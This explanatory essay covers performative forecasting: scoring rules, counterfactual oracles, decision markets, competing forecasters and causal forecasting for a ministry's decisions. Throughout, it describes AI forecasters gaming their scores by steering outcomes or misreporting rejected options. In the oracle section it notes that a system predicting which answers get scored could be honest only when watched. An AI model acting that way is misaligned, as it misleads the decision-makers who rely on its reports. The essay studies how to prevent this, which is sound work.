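| Announced chance | True chance afterwards | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. Honesty normally earns the best score because a forecast can't affect the uncertainty term, q(1 − q). Here the true chance q depends on the forecast p, so a forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. Announcing 0% or 100% adds 0.01 to the miscalibration term but takes 0.16 off the uncertainty term. Both announcements earn the same score, although a run is nine times as likely after an announcement of 100% as after one of 0%.

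A system could come to steer events this way without anyone intending it. Hudson (2024) suggests in *Joint Scoring Rules* that economic competition could select for such systems, or that a system trained on past events could start steering once its forecasts influence new events.

Even a weak influence of the forecast on the outcome can make an inaccurate forecast score best. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true chance that results from making it. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.24 + 0.2p. A forecast of 30% would be accurate, but the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 23.3%, which makes the true chance 28.7%. The paper shows that under the Brier score this error is at most the strength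 of the influence (here 0.2) times the forecast's distance from 50%, and in this example it equals that limit. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10.

Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as desired on yes/no questions, but they are impractical. To keep the error below 0.7 percentage points in the bank example, their rule would penalize a mistake near 67% about 12,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

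*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead proposes scoring only the miscalibration. We can't determine q from a single outcome, but two outcomes can give an unbiased estimate of the miscalibration. If two similar banks independently face the same forecast, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − q)², which is lowest when the forecast is self-consistent. The ministry can't do this for a pandemic, which has only one outcome.

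Even a self-consistent forecast, one that matches the probability of the event once it is announced, can do harm. In one example, announcing a 50% chance of a bank run makes a run five times as likely as announcing 0% does. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank with three self-consistent forecasts of a run: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% get the same expected score, which is better than that of 60%, but savers and the bank would prefer 10%.

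Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people respond to it. Suppose the laboratory precaution always works, and the ministry takes it whenever the forecast chance of a release is above 0.1%. Without the precaution, the true chance is 1%. If the forecast is 1%, the ministry takes the precaution and there is no release. If the forecast is 0.05%, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 1%. By acting on 1,000 correct warnings of 1%, the ministry would prevent about ten releases, but the record would show 1,000 warnings and no releases. The official should therefore keep the scores of forecasts that people acted on separate from the rest.

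### Forecasts that nobody has read

A forecast can't influence events if nobody reads it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this fact to design a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. On a small, random share of questions, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. On the rest, people read the answer and the system gets no score. The system's best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

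Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run when no forecast appears. The system would forecast 20%, and savers who read the forecast would raise the chance to 26%. For the laboratory, however, the ministry wants to know what would happen without a warning. The system would forecast a 1% chance of a release, the ministry would take the precaution, and the system wouldn't be marked down if no release occurred.

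Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

If the software hides 1% of the answers and scores only those, a record of 300 scored forecasts takes 30,000 questions, and the ministry has to manage without those 300 forecasts. It can't ask a second system instead, because the first would then take the effect of the second system's answer into account. The system also must not be able to predict which answers the software will hide, or it could be honest only when scored and mislead readers the rest of the time without lowering its score. *Counterfactual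 Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be withheld, but the result depends on that model.

Scoring two forecasters against each other also reduces the reward for steering the outcome, because making the outcome more predictable helps both of them and gives neither an advantage. Suppose each forecaster's score is the other's Brier score minus its own, and the chance of a bank run depends on the average of their forecasts. If both forecast 0%, the chance is 10%. If one then switches to 10%, the chance rises to 14% and that forecaster gains an expected lead of 0.018. If both forecast 50%, one that moves its forecast by d falls behind by an expected 0.2d².

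### Why rejected options are a problem

The ministry can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for a separate forecast for each action it might take. For the laboratory, "1% without the precaution and 0% with it" is correct whatever the ministry does. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts can always be correct if the forecast affects the event only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the event.

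The ministry can check only the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose it has two plans for containing an outbreak and will choose the one with the better forecast. Plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B has a 25% chance. These probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Hudson recounts. If the system reports honestly, the ministry chooses A and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead gives A only a 20% chance and reports honestly on B, the ministry chooses B and the expected score is 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast for A is never scored, because nobody tries plan A.

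The dishonest system's record would show good calibration, because over many such decisions the plans it rated at 25% would work about 25% of the time. But the ministry would succeed half as often as it could have. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule this out if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

Forecasters may also want to steer a decision towards the option they know most about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the rejected ones. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company using such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market's forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths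 for wind. An expert knows that solar's true chance is one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point.

### Choosing at random

A decision-maker can remove the incentive to lie by sometimes choosing at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the ministry chooses option a with probability d_a and the expected score for that option is S_a, the overall expected score is

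Σ d_a × (S_a / d_a) = Σ S_a.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing them. Suppose the ministry takes the plan with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. An honest system has an expected total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. If it forecasts 20% for plan A instead, the total rises to 0.5275, which is worse. The false forecast now adds 0.09 to the total, which is the squared error in the forecast for A.

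Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for every option are strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. This is hard to accept when an option is terrible. A ministry can't credibly promise to ignore an epidemic one time in 1,000, and forecasters who doubt the promise have no reason to be honest. Making bad options very unlikely also makes the scores very noisy, because an option chosen one time in 1,000 has its score multiplied by 1,000. As that chance shrinks, the possible payment to forecasters grows without limit.

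### Paying for success

If the official can measure success, another solution is to give the forecaster a stake in it. Suppose the system recommends a plan and earns one point if the plan works, minus its Brier score for that plan. If the plan has probability q and the system reports it honestly, its expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) = q².

The reward is 0.25 for plan A and 0.0625 for plan B, so the system gets the higher reward by recommending A. Under the Brier score, its best strategy is still to forecast honestly for whichever plan is chosen.

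In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all proper rules of this kind amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. In the example, each share pays one point if the plan works, and the price rises as the forecaster buys more. The forecaster buys until the price reaches its estimate of the plan's chance of success, so the final price reveals that estimate.

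However, the official may learn too little. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when a plan can end in many ways, these rules can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what its expected value is, not about how likely a particular outcome is. The official might therefore learn that a plan is good on average without learning that it has a small chance of causing a disaster.

Hudson adds that it is often hard to put a value on every outcome, and that some outcomes could change what the decision-maker values or can report. An AI system with a stake in measured success also has a reason to influence the measurement. The resulting score partly reflects how difficult the ministry's problems were, so the official can't compare it with an ordinary Brier score.

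### Competing forecasters

Hudson's method avoids both random choices and the need to value outcomes. Two forecasters predict the outcome of every option, and the ministry uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each. It chooses the option that looks best on those forecasts, then scores each forecaster by how much more accurate it was than the other on that option.

Suppose both forecasters falsely say 20% for plan A and honestly say 25% for plan B. The ministry chooses B, and neither forecaster leads. Either could change its forecast for A to 50%, which would make the ministry choose A and give that forecaster an expected lead of 0.09. If both instead exaggerate plan B's chance as 90%, either can gain an expected lead of 0.4225 by saying 25%, because the other's forecast will still lead the ministry to choose B.

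Hudson proves that the ministry chooses the best option whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report. Both forecasters then report honestly on that option, though their forecasts for the rejected options may be inaccurate. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters won't.

Hudson also tested the method by training small models in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete remained accurate and led to better decisions. Because the training method let models learn directly from their influence on the decision, the experiment shows that competition can remove this behaviour but doesn't show how often it would arise.

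Like other relative scores, a competitive score doesn't show whether either forecaster is any good, so the ministry would still have to compare both forecasters with a reference forecast.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A correct conditional forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Alexander asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists, even if their policies do no harm.

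Suppose ministries often close schools when an outbreak looks severe. Half of outbreaks look severe, and ministries close schools in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. These invented figures give the chance that many people will fall ill:

| How the outbreak looks | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 80% |
| Mild | 5% | 10% |
| All outbreaks, as ministries actually choose | 54.5% | 17% |
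| All outbreaks, if every ministry made the same choice | 32.5% | 45% |

Closing schools reduces the risk in both kinds of outbreak. But 90% of the outbreaks with closed schools look severe, compared with 10% of those with open schools, so the correct conditional forecasts are 54.5% if schools close and 17% if they stay open. An official who chose the action with the lower forecast would keep schools open and increase the risk.

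The last row gives the answer to the causal question. It averages the risks in severe and mild outbreaks, weighting each type of outbreak by how common it is overall rather than how common it is after a particular decision. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this with many more variables. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

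The method fails if it leaves out something that influences both the decision and the outcome. Adding variables can also introduce errors. If closing schools works by reducing contact between children, a forecaster that compares only cases with equal contact will miss the benefit. The official can help by telling the system everything that might affect the decision, including unwritten doubts. Choosing at random solves the problem more reliably, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how severe the outbreak looks.

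To set the threshold for taking a precaution, the official also needs a causal estimate of how much the precaution would reduce the loss. A system can be excellent at forecasting losses without being able to provide this estimate.

### What is known about AI systems

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The institute does not appear to have published the results, so the size of the gap and the number of questions are unknown.

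Today's systems are better, but nobody has shown by how much. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. But on ordinary questions, the best bots had nearly tied with professionals that summer. The institute expects results from a new benchmark within a few months.

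People are already using these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks a group of AI models each week how high the risk of catastrophes is and how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute presents these conditional forecasts as a way to study how policies affect the risk. They may be useful for generating ideas, but the earlier test is a reason not to base policy on them yet. The forecasting company FutureSearch offers a separate function for choices the user controls. Its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, correctly explains that such choices raise causal questions, but that doesn't show that the function's answers are accurate.

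The institute also plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what happens under each option. With 1,000 replays of each of two options, they could measure the difference in success rates to within about 4 percentage points, and more replays would reduce that margin.

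Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. This is plausible but untested. A model can learn Freeciv's fixed rules, but nobody has a complete list of what affects an epidemic. Good results in Freeciv would leave open whether the skill carries over to the real world, though poor results would be a strong warning.

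### The record an adviser needs

Before trusting a system's advice, the ministry would need evidence of what happens when it doesn't follow that advice. It could start with small decisions where either option is acceptable, such as which of two vaccination reminder letters to send in each district. The system would register forecasts for both letters, and the ministry would then toss a coin to decide whether to send the recommended one. Random choice would prevent misleading comparisons between districts and give the system an incentive to forecast honestly for both letters.

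Suppose the recommended letter meets its target in 55% of districts and the other letter in 45%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 780 unrelated decisions, split evenly between the two letters. If the ministry instead followed the advice nine times out of ten, it would make about 220 decisions against the advice rather than 390, but it would need about 2,200 decisions in total.

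The ministry also needs to know whether the system gives better advice than the ministry's own staff. It can learn this only from decisions on which the two disagree. If they disagree one time in five, collecting 780 disagreements takes about 3,900 decisions. The official should also check whether the system predicts the size of the benefits accurately, by grouping decisions with similar predicted improvements and measuring the average improvement that followed. A system might usually pick the better option but exaggerate its benefits, which would lead the ministry to spend too much.

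A good record with reminder letters is only weak evidence that the system's advice on pandemic policy is good, and the ministry can't decide at random whether to prepare for a pandemic. It may be able to randomise parts of the preparation, such as which hospitals receive new equipment first or which districts try a new way of tracing contacts. The system could forecast the results with and without each measure, and the ministry could score those forecasts within months. This would test the system's advice on measures the ministry might use, but not its advice on how they would work together in a pandemic.
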